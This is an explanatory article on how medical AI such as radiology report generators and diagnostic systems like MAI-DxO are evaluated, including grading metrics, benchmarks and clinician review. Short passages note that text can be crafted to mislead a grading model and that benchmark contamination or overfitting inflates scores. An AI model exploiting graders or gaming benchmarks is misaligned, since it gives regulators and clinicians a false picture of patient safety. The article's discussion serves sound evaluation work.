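Until recently the FDA had very similar guidance, which it adopted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum in December 2017. Its three parts were valid clinical association, analytical validation and clinical validation. The agency withdrew it on 7 January 2026, the day after revising its policies on decision support and wellness products, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). In *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, McCarty (2026) wrote that the withdrawal seemed to fit the FDA's wider relaxation of digital health rules.

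The guidance was never binding, so withdrawing it did not change any legal requirement, and reviewers can still ask for the same studies. But companies that sell in both markets have lost a shared framework. The FDA's general advice on testing AI devices is still only a 2025 draft, although the agency has separate guidance for some types of device, including detection aids in radiology.

### What the public record contains

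The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Outsiders usually cannot read a company's full submission, so they depend on the FDA's published summaries.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 audit, covered 691 devices that reached the market between 1995 and 2023. Only 305 of their summaries stated how the maker collected its data. Of these, 252 described retrospective data, 49 prospective data and four both, so 53 of the 691 devices (8%) had reported prospective data. Six summaries reported a randomised trial. Among the 323 summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If a third of those 300 patients had the disease, the study would include 100 true cases, the same number as in the calculation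 above.

Subgroup reporting was also rare. The auditors found demographic characteristics for 31 devices (4.5%) and an assessment of bias for 60 (8.7%), most often by sex or age. Published research is somewhat better. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a 2026 review of radiology products, examined 545 validation studies. Of these, 392 reported patient numbers by age, sex or ethnicity, but only 77 also reported the software's performance in each group. Most researchers therefore had at least some of the information needed for a subgroup analysis but did not publish one.

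Evidence on patient outcomes is the rarest kind. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in August 2026, found registered trials for 34 devices. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial, compared with 12 of 126 cardiovascular devices.

These audits cover only what companies have disclosed or registered, which is less than what they have done. A maker may have given the FDA subgroup results that the summary leaves out, and companies often do not register studies of archived images. Hospitals still need the missing information, because they have to decide from the public record whether a product suits their patients. In its 2025 draft, the FDA encourages makers to put more of this information in the summary, for example in a model card, but does not require one.

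### Accuracy and benefit

Critics of this evidence argue that an accurate test does not necessarily help patients. A correct flag from program A helps only if the radiologist has not already seen the pneumothorax, the treating doctor learns of it in time, and the treatment does more good than harm. A more sensitive program might mainly find small air pockets that would have healed by themselves. Its measured accuracy would improve, but more patients would get unnecessary chest drains. A reader study would miss this harm because it ends with the diagnosis.

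Device law does not always require outcome trials. A 510(k) submission must show that a device is equivalent to an existing one, and the FDA's draft lists outcome studies as only one of several kinds of acceptable evidence. EU law counts outcomes related to diagnosis as a clinical benefit. Outcome trials can also be impractical. A trial that measured blindness, for example, would have to follow many patients for years, and by then the maker might have replaced the software.

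The reply is convincing when other research has already shown that finding the disease helps. Abràmoff and colleagues point to widespread evidence that early detection of diabetic retinopathy is effective, so developers of a test that finds the same disease can reasonably rely on that evidence. They say the same case cannot yet be made for glaucoma, another eye disease. The reply also works for Program A if it finds the kind of pneumothorax that doctors already treat. Accuracy is weaker evidence of benefit for software that finds milder disease or predicts a risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

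A maker that recorded its test patients' age and sex can calculate results for those subgroups from a study it has already completed, so the difficulty of running outcome trials does not excuse leaving those results out.

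## How can a free-text report or an open-ended answer be tested?

Before testing program C, which drafts a whole report, its maker must decide what counts as an error. Two radiologists can describe the same X-ray in different words and both be right. Errors also differ in severity. Calling a small pneumothorax "tiny" hardly matters, but naming the wrong lung could lead a doctor to put a chest drain into the healthy side. Small changes in wording can also alter the meaning. For example, changing "no pneumothorax" to "no large pneumothorax" leaves open the possibility of a small one.

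An examiner can score a free-text report by dividing it into separate statements and comparing them with a reference list of findings. Suppose a draft makes 10 statements, of which 9 are right, and those 9 match 9 of the 12 findings on the list. Then 90% of its statements are right, but it includes only 75% of the findings it should. The maker needs to report both figures, because a program that writes shorter drafts will usually make fewer false statements and more omissions. The 75% is comparable to sensitivity. Specificity has no counterpart, because it depends on counting correct negatives, and nobody can list every false statement that a draft might have contained.

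### Expert review, and how many reports it takes

The most direct method is to have clinicians check the text. Garcia and colleagues describe a test of Med-PaLM M, a medical model from Google, on 246 chest X-rays. In blinded evaluations, clinicians compared its reports side by side with radiologists' reports. They rated accuracy, relevance and usefulness, and chose the report they preferred.

Reviewers' preference for a report is weak evidence that it is safe. A radiologist may prefer the clearer of two reports without noticing that it leaves out a nodule. Giving reviewers the image and asking them to list each error with its type and severity is more informative. Garcia and colleagues consider expert review the most clinically relevant method, but also expensive and variable. They recommend blinding, randomisation and structured checklists to limit reviewers' biases.

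The expense matters because testing prose takes a lot of reports. Suppose a report contains 20 statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole report is right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18% of reports would therefore contain at least one error, even though a maker could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy per statement. For 99% of reports to contain no errors, about 99.95% of statements would have to be correct.

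Errors in real reports are unlikely to be independent, since a blurred image may cause several at once. The share of wholly correct reports could range from 80%, if no report had more than one error, to 99%, if errors always occurred together. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the low end of that range.

Most of those errors may be trivial, so the maker also needs to know how often a serious one occurs. Suppose that experts check 300 reports and find no serious errors. The true rate *p* could still be above zero. The highest rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one at which 300 clean reports in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

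(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If experts find no serious errors in 300 reports, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about one in 100. At that rate, a hospital group producing 1,000 drafts a day would have about ten serious errors a day before radiologists corrected any. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of reports checked, provided none contains a serious error. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reports without a serious error, and more if the experts find even one.

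The median sample size was 300 cases among the FDA summaries that stated one. A test of that size can give a rough estimate of a classifier's sensitivity, but it reveals little about dangerous sentences that a free-text system writes only rarely.

### The same draft run twice

Many language models can produce different text from the same image, so testing one draft per image may not be enough. For example, two programs can each be right 90% of the time on average, where the first has a 10% chance of error on every image and the second is always right on 90% of images and always wrong on the rest. A test with one run per image cannot distinguish them. With five runs per image, the first program gets all five right on about 59% of images (0.9⁵), and the second does so on 90%.

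The stable program's errors are harder to detect, because running it again would only repeat the mistake. Running the unstable program several times would often expose a disagreement, which could prompt a radiologist to look again.

Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, repeatedly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 diagnostic challenges from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, with images and multiple-choice answers. The model was right every time on nine cases, wrong every time on ten and right 90% of the time on one. Because a model can be consistently wrong, a maker should not present consistency as evidence of accuracy. These proportions do not apply to current report generators, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model and free text leaves more room for variation than multiple choice.

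Running the program repeatedly on the same X-rays also does not add patients. Five drafts for each of 60 X-rays make 300 reports, but not the 300 independent cases that the calculation above assumes. If the program handles one unusual kind of X-ray badly and none of the 60 is of that kind, further runs on them will not reveal the problem.

### How automatic scores grade a report with the wrong side

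Developers usually cannot pay experts to read thousands of drafts after every change to a model, so they use automatic scores that compare each draft with a radiologist's report. The scores differ in what they count, as a short invented example shows. The radiologist's report reads:

"Small right apical pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal."

"Apical" means at the top of the lung, and a pleural effusion is fluid around it. One draft is identical except that it has "left" in place of "right". This is the wrong-side draft. The reworded draft is correct but phrased differently:

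"Small pneumothorax at the right apex. Cardiac silhouette within normal limits. No effusion."

| Score | Wrong-side draft | Reworded draft |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.81 | 0 |
| CheXbert (14 labels) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RadGraph (findings and their relations) | About 0.86 | About 0.4 |
| RadCliQ (predicted number of errors) | Probably low, which is good | Probably higher |
| GREEN (findings matched and errors listed) | 0.67 | 1.00 |

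BLEU dates from 2002, when researchers developed it for machine translation. It checks how many of the draft's single words, and runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. Ignoring punctuation, the wrong-side draft matches 10 of 11 words, 8 of 10 pairs, 7 of 9 triples and 6 of 8 runs of four. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root:

(10/11 × 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.81

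The reworded draft shares six words with the reference but no pair of consecutive words, so its standard BLEU score is zero. The dangerous draft therefore scores far higher than the correct one.

CheXbert, a language model from 2020, allows reports to be compared by labels instead of words. It checks a chest X-ray report for 14 categories, such as pneumothorax and pleural effusion, and marks each as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Rewording a finding therefore does not lower the score, but the labels do not record which side of the body a finding is on, so both drafts get a perfect score.

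Labels are still useful because they turn text back into a fixed output. An examiner can reduce each of program C's drafts to a yes-or-no label for pneumothorax and calculate sensitivity as for program A. Extracting labels from reports once required a specially trained model for each use, but *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025) describes how general language models can now do it accurately with only a suitable prompt. A maker could add a label for the side of the pneumothorax, but the test would still miss any error the list of labels doesn't cover.

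RadGraph, from 2021, extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them, such as "pneumothorax, located at, apical". On one plausible reading, the reference contains nine items (findings and body parts) and six relations, and the wrong-side draft matches eight of the items and five of the relations. Averaging 8/9 and 5/6 gives a score of about 0.86. The wrong side lowers the score, but it counts no more than a mistake about any other item. The reworded draft also loses marks, because RadGraph does not treat "apex" and "apical" as the same item.

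RadCliQ, from 2023, combines word overlap, similarity of meaning, a comparison based on CheXbert and the RadGraph score, weighted to predict how many errors radiologists would count. It does not identify the errors. The wrong-side draft scores well on most of these measures, so RadCliQ would probably predict few errors for it.

GREEN, from 2024, uses a language model to list the errors. The model matches findings between the two reports and sorts mistakes into types, such as a false finding, an omission or a wrong location, and into clinically significant and insignificant ones. The score is

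matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

If the model works as intended, the wrong-side draft has two matched findings and one significant error, so it scores 2/3. The reworded draft scores 3/3. GREEN is the only one of the five that clearly ranks the two drafts correctly, and the developer can see from its list what went wrong.

The average score can still hide serious errors. If both reports shared ten more normal findings, the draft that names the wrong side would score 12/13, or 0.92, but the patient would be in just as much danger. A maker should therefore report how many drafts contain a serious error as well as the average score.

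All five scores compare the draft with one radiologist's report rather than with the image, so a mistake in the report can distort the score. If the radiologist missed a rib fracture that program C found, the scores count the program's correct sentence as an error. If both missed it, the omission doesn't lower the draft's score. For a regulatory test, a list of findings agreed on by several experts would be a better reference than a routine report.

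### When a model can act as the grader

GREEN is an example of model-based grading, in which one model evaluates another's output. A model can grade thousands of reports overnight, and Garcia and colleagues think this could also help makers watch for declining performance after a product is sold. But any error the grading model makes becomes an error in the results.

These errors can be large when the thing being measured is rare. Suppose that 2% of drafts contain a serious error, and that the grader flags 90% of those drafts but also 3% of the others. It will flag 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 4.7% of all drafts. More than half of the flags will be wrong, and the program will appear to make serious errors more than twice as often as it does. A grader that missed half of the drafts with serious errors and raised no false alarms would flag only 1% of drafts, half the true rate.

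The maker can correct for this if it knows how often the grader is wrong. With a measured rate *m*, a hit rate *h* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the true rate is

(*m* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*) = (0.0474 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02

Finding *h* and *f* requires experts to grade some of the reports that the model grades, including enough with serious errors. Model grading can therefore reduce the experts' work but not eliminate it.

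Garcia and colleagues list several biases to look for in such a check. A grader may favour the first answer it reads, longer answers, or text generated by the same model as itself. Text can also be written to mislead it. An examiner can counter some of this by shuffling the order of the answers and using a grader unrelated to the product. Garcia and colleagues add that a grader used after the product is on sale must first be shown to replicate human assessment, and needs rechecking because its performance may drift.

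Studies that compare automatic scores with radiologists often report a correlation, which shows whether the score tends to rank reports as radiologists do. This helps in choosing between models, but a score can correlate well overall and still miss one rare kind of error. CheXbert, for example, misses errors about which side a finding is on. A more direct test is to take correct reports, swap left and right or delete a finding, and count how often the grader detects the error.

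The case for model grading is strongest when the grader has a trusted reference answer, a specific list of errors to look for, and a record of agreement with experts on the same type of text. A grader that must determine what is true on its own is the hardest to justify, because it may have the same gaps in medical knowledge as the model it is grading. Garcia and colleagues conclude that for safety-critical uses, current evidence supports using model grading alongside human evaluation but not in place of it.

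### Benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark is a shared set of test cases with a scoring method fixed in advance. Benchmarks make models easy to compare because every model gets the same cases. In August 2026, the FDA proposed elements for benchmarks of generative devices. MedQA, a well-known medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from the US licensing examination. Garcia and colleagues cite research in which models that did well on such questions struggled with more complex clinical scenarios modelled on medical students' practical examinations.

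Contamination occurs when test cases were in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer, and its score will overstate how well it handles new patients. Developers can also overfit a model to a benchmark by repeatedly choosing whichever version scores best on it.

An experiment in programming shows how much contamination could inflate scores. When researchers made subtle changes to the problems in HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, the scores of 51 models fell by an average of 39.4%. Garcia and colleagues say the result suggests potential overfitting, but some of the new problems may have been harder, so contamination need not explain the whole drop.

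The problem is harder to rule out for products built on foundation models. The maker of program C can keep test images away from its own developers, but it may not know whether the foundation model's supplier trained on them, for example as part of a public collection of X-rays and reports. The safest test cases are those that hospitals have never released. Cases more recent than the model's training data also work, but only until the supplier releases a newer model.

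### MAI-DxO and open-ended diagnosis

An open-ended diagnosis is easier to grade than a report because it usually has one final answer to compare with the correct diagnosis. It is harder to make the evaluation resemble a doctor's work. Many benchmarks supply all the relevant facts at once, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

Microsoft tried to reproduce this process in a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its benchmark, SDBench, turns published cases into simulated consultations, and its diagnostic system is called MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains the design in detail.

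Each consultation begins with a short summary that might include the patient's age and main symptoms. The system under test can ask a question, order a test or give a final diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system specifically asks for it. If the file lacks the result of a requested test, the gatekeeper generates a realistic one, because "not available" would hint that the request was misguided. A third model, the judge, grades the diagnosis, and the benchmark adds up the estimated cost of the tests.

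MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five medical roles. One role keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little. In one case, a hospital patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without these roles, OpenAI's o3 model suggested a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the roles, the system asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right one for $795.

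In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from NEJM, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems.

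Chance cannot explain a gap this large. The Wilson formula used for program A gives an interval of about 78% to 87% for a result of 83% in 304 cases. The more important questions are whether the grading was fair and the cases representative.

### Was the grading fair?

The 2025 version used o3 to grade diagnoses, giving it the correct diagnosis, the full case file and a five-point scale written by physicians. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct. A 4 meant that the core disease was right and any missing detail would leave the patient's care largely unchanged. A 3 meant a major error, such as the wrong cause or location of the disease, that would alter further tests or the outlook. This method handles rewording well, since "bacterial endocarditis" can match a longer name for the same heart infection.

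Physicians at Microsoft independently graded 56 diagnoses from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and 56 from human participants. They disagreed with the judge on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought its grade was too strict. Nori and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the humans'. Kappa is useful here because raw agreement can be high even when a judge can't distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones. If 85% of diagnoses are right, a judge that approves all of them will agree with physicians 85% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

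The judge could have been biased, because the main configuration of MAI-DxO also ran on o3, so the model was grading its own answers. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap, since the physicians' check found that the judge made few errors and was too harsh in most of them. A regulatory test would still be better with a different model as judge and physicians from outside the company checking its grades.

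The gatekeeper also had to be checked, because it had access to the diagnosis and could have revealed it when inventing results. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

To guard against contamination, the team kept the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, hidden until the system was complete. Most of them had appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these cases as on the older ones, which is good evidence that contamination did not inflate the scores of the models tested in 2025. Newer models may have trained on those 56 cases, so testing them would require new cases.

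### What simulated cases can and cannot establish

Simulated cases can show that a system gathers information well and reaches the right diagnosis from it. Every participant starts from the same facts, and researchers can repeat a consultation or compare two systems without risk to a patient. They can also track costs, although SDBench's cost figures are estimates based on one US health system's prices.

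The scores make the comparison with physicians look more conclusive than it is. The 21 physicians in the 2025 version were all generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They would normally refer many of these patients to specialists, and the 2026 study did not test specialist teams either. The 2025 version also barred physicians from using search engines, mainly to keep them from finding the published cases. The 2026 study partly addressed this limitation by letting some physicians use references, which raised their score by 14 percentage points but left it far below MAI-DxO's.

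A bigger limitation is that none of the NEJM patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. A system that suspects a rare disease in everyone might do well on these cases but cause much needless testing in a family doctor's surgery. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice. But according to the *SDBench* project page, the benchmark's non-NEJM clinical cases come from hospital records that resemble discharge summaries, so they may still leave out many people whom a doctor would examine and send home.

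A test that scores only the final answer can also miss poor reasoning behind a correct one. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who found that leading models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible diagnoses. That list matters early in a patient's care, when the doctor must decide which dangers to rule out first. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue that benchmarks should assess clinical reasoning, process safety and resource use as well as final outputs. SDBench covers resource use through its cost estimates, but its accuracy score depends only on the final diagnosis.

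Tests that use real patient records are closer to practice. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases. The article still advises treating such models as adjuncts until prospective studies have validated them. A written record contains what a clinician has already noticed and chosen to record, but a system that talks to patients has to obtain that information itself.

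In regulatory terms, the MAI-DxO study measures standalone performance and compares it with that of unaided physicians. It does not test physicians using the system, as a reader study would, or follow patients to see whether they recover sooner. Microsoft plans a prospective study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. EconoTimes reports that the company has given no start date.

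## Does review by a clinician make an AI-drafted output safe?

Many rules and product claims are based on the assumption that a clinician will read an AI draft, correct it and sign it. The FDA's radiology example includes this step, and criterion 4 depends on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation. If the assumption holds, most errors in a draft never reach the patient, but the evidence supports it only partly. Radiologists who edit AI drafts have so far produced reports about as good as those they write themselves. However, clinicians often follow wrong advice planted by researchers, and they are especially poor at noticing what the software has missed.

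A signature shows only that there was a reviewer. To find an error, the reviewer needs enough time, information to check the draft against, and a reason to keep looking when most drafts are fine. A radiologist checking program C's draft can compare it with the X-ray on the screen, but a doctor checking a summary of a long patient record will rarely have time to look up every statement.

### AI drafts in everyday practice

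The largest study of drafts in live use comes from Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they started using the drafts. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which half had started as AI drafts, and the two halves' scores for accuracy and wording did not differ significantly. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones.

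Before signing, the radiologists made changes amounting to 31% of the words in a typical chest draft and 63% in a typical draft for other parts of the body, although some of these edits were probably stylistic.

The study was not randomised. Radiologists selected the draft from a menu, so they may have used it more often on simple films, and the researchers matched the two sets only by radiologist and by whether the X-ray showed the chest. But colleagues without the drafts did not get faster over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation.

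The finding on quality is less secure than the finding on time. Ratings of 400 assisted reports could reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small rise in rare, serious errors. Corrections are a poor measure of errors because somebody has to notice the mistake first. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found errors in 14.6% of 800 consecutive emergency reports, about a hundred times the share that Northwestern's radiologists corrected. The hospitals and definitions differ, but the gap suggests that most errors are never corrected.

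Smaller studies also favour drafts. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who worked from drafts scored 4.36 for report quality, against 4.12 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist then finalised every report. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot with simulated drafts, some containing errors. Median reporting time fell by 24% with no apparent loss of accuracy, but there were only about 30 readings in each condition.

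The research is weak overall. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies and judged none to be at low risk of bias. They also found that drafts do not always save time. AI assistance cut reading time for brain MRI scans from 61 to 53 seconds, but editing took longer when the software drafted the impression (the report's conclusion).

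Reviewers do not have to catch every error for AI drafts to match current practice. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) reports that radiologists found faulty sentences in 12.3% of unedited drafts from a system called MAIRA-X and in 11.0% of reports written by radiologists. If reviewers fixed just 11% of the faulty drafts and added no errors of their own, the final reports would contain faulty sentences about as often as radiologists' reports do now. This is a strong argument for drafting software, but the comparison gives all errors equal weight and leaves out findings that a radiologist would have seen without the draft but misses because of it.

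### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can measure that effect by showing clinicians advice with known errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

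Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered a set containing errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all the cases, including three with sound advice. If the errors did not affect scores on those three, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points on average. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

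The trial shows that training did not protect these physicians from bad advice. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Experienced clinicians are better at catching an AI's errors, but not enough to make their review a reliable safeguard. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

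These experiments include far more errors than a good product would make, so they show how people respond to a wrong suggestion, not how often patients are harmed. A lower error rate could make each error more dangerous, because a radiologist who has seen hundreds of accurate drafts has less reason to doubt the next one.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring about whether clinicians simply copy AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects used few AI-drafted replies to patients and had to edit nearly all of those they sent. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors weren't copying its text wholesale, but neither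 finding shows whether they would catch a plausible error.

### Checking a mark and checking a paragraph

When software marks one place on an image, the radiologist looks there and accepts or rejects the mark. A draft report may contain 20 claims, and the radiologist has to work out where on the image to check each one. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. Fluent, confident prose may add to the effect, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

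Omissions appear harder to catch than false claims, even when the software only marks images. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study by Adnan Taib and colleagues in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with or without AI while the researchers tracked their eyes. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, radiologists using it found 39% of the cancers, compared with 71% for those reading alone. Those using AI also fixed their gaze on the image slightly less often. In the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, radiologists using it had a median specificity of 39%, compared with 21% for those reading alone. The study was small and tested one company's software.

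A draft report could make this worse. A draft that omits a lung nodule may still describe the heart, the ribs and the rest of the lungs, which makes the search look complete, whereas an unmarked film gives no sign that anyone has searched it. To find the omission, the radiologist has to read the whole film as if there were no draft.

That limits how much time a draft can safely save. Radiologists can safely spend less time dictating, but spending less time looking at the image might do harm. The Northwestern study measured only total documentation time, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from each. Huang and colleagues calculate that the saving would reduce the radiologist shifts needed for the work from about 79 to 67. A hospital that cut those shifts would have none of the saved time left for more careful checking.

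Medical notes present the same problem. *For the record*, a review paper on software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

### Safeguards for the reviewer

Linking each sentence of a draft to the part of the image it describes can make the draft easier to check. The closest evidence comes from heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced a model's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong recommendation before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without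 a heatmap and 17.8% with one.

Some of that improvement may be due to practice, since the heatmap session always came last. Links would also help only with checking statements in the draft, because a missing finding has no sentence to link.

The software could also explain its reasoning in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

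| Output shown | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

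Radiologists did best overall when GPT-4 showed step-by-step reasoning, but they followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as when it gave almost no explanation. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the benefit was no longer significant.

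These radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis more often when it topped a ranked list than when it was the only answer offered. That is awkward for US policy, under which offering several options helps software qualify as non-device decision support, because a list is supposed to leave the choice to the clinician. The radiologists may sometimes have reached the same wrong diagnosis independently, so the percentages may overstate the software's influence somewhat.

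There is less evidence for showing clinicians the model's uncertainty, because none of these experiments tested the effect of showing it. Uncertainty is also hard to show well for generated text, because a model's probability for the next word is not the probability that the patient has the disease.

Results are mixed on whether it is safer to require clinicians to form their own opinion before they see the AI's output. In the heatmap experiment, radiologists who had already made a correct reading changed it to match a wrong recommendation in 33.9% of cases, almost the same as when they saw the AI first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of order with 70 US physicians and a customised GPT-4. Physicians who answered first scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the model's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first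 scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, so their trial provides little evidence about protection from bad advice. They did find an unexpected drawback to having the physician answer first. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the model did. A second opinion is worth less if the model has already seen the first, so the maker should have the model analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer.

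An independent first read also takes much of the time a draft is meant to save. A fixed checklist may be a better compromise for catching omissions. If every report has a line for pneumothorax, the software can't omit it unnoticed, though it can still fill in the line wrongly. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* describes a 2026 study in which structured reports directed radiologists' attention to the image, and structured reports prefilled by AI improved the radiologists' accuracy. Like the labels used to score drafts, a checklist covers only the findings its designers anticipated.

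Hospitals can also check reports after a radiologist has signed them. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes software that compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their signed reports. The software flagged 5,289 discrepancies, and radiologists confirmed 35 of them as clinically relevant misses, including six pneumothoraces. That is about 150 alerts for each confirmed miss, so someone has to fund the work of sorting them. As with automatic grading, the checking software should use a different model from the one that wrote the draft.

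### Reports that no clinician reviews

Some European products have no reviewer for certain cases, which avoids the problem of careless review in those cases. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a class IIb certificate in 2022. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, it issues final reports only for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Because the software sorts the X-rays by its own confidence, no clinician has to interpret a confidence score. Oxipit first runs the software on a hospital's old images, then uses it to write preliminary reports that staff monitor, and only then uses it to report without a radiologist.

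This claim is much easier to test than an open report because the test depends mainly on two numbers: how many abnormal films the software wrongly reports as normal, and how many normal films it can take off the radiologists' list. Oxipit (2022) reported a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% on 10,000 X-rays from Finnish primary care. The announcement attaches both figures to identifying normal films, but they make sense only if sensitivity refers to catching abnormal ones.

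Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 films are abnormal. At those rates, the software would wrongly clear two of them and correctly clear 3,276 of the 9,000 normal ones. About one in 1,600 of its reports would be wrong, and radiologists would have a third fewer films to read. The software keeps errors this rare by passing every doubtful film to a radiologist, including nearly two-thirds of the normal ones, which is why its specificity is low. Program C cannot limit its errors this way if it has to draft a report for every patient.

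Independent researchers in Denmark also tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. AuntMinnie reports that the tool could have removed up to 28% of the normal X-rays from the workload, and that the lead researcher found no major mistakes.

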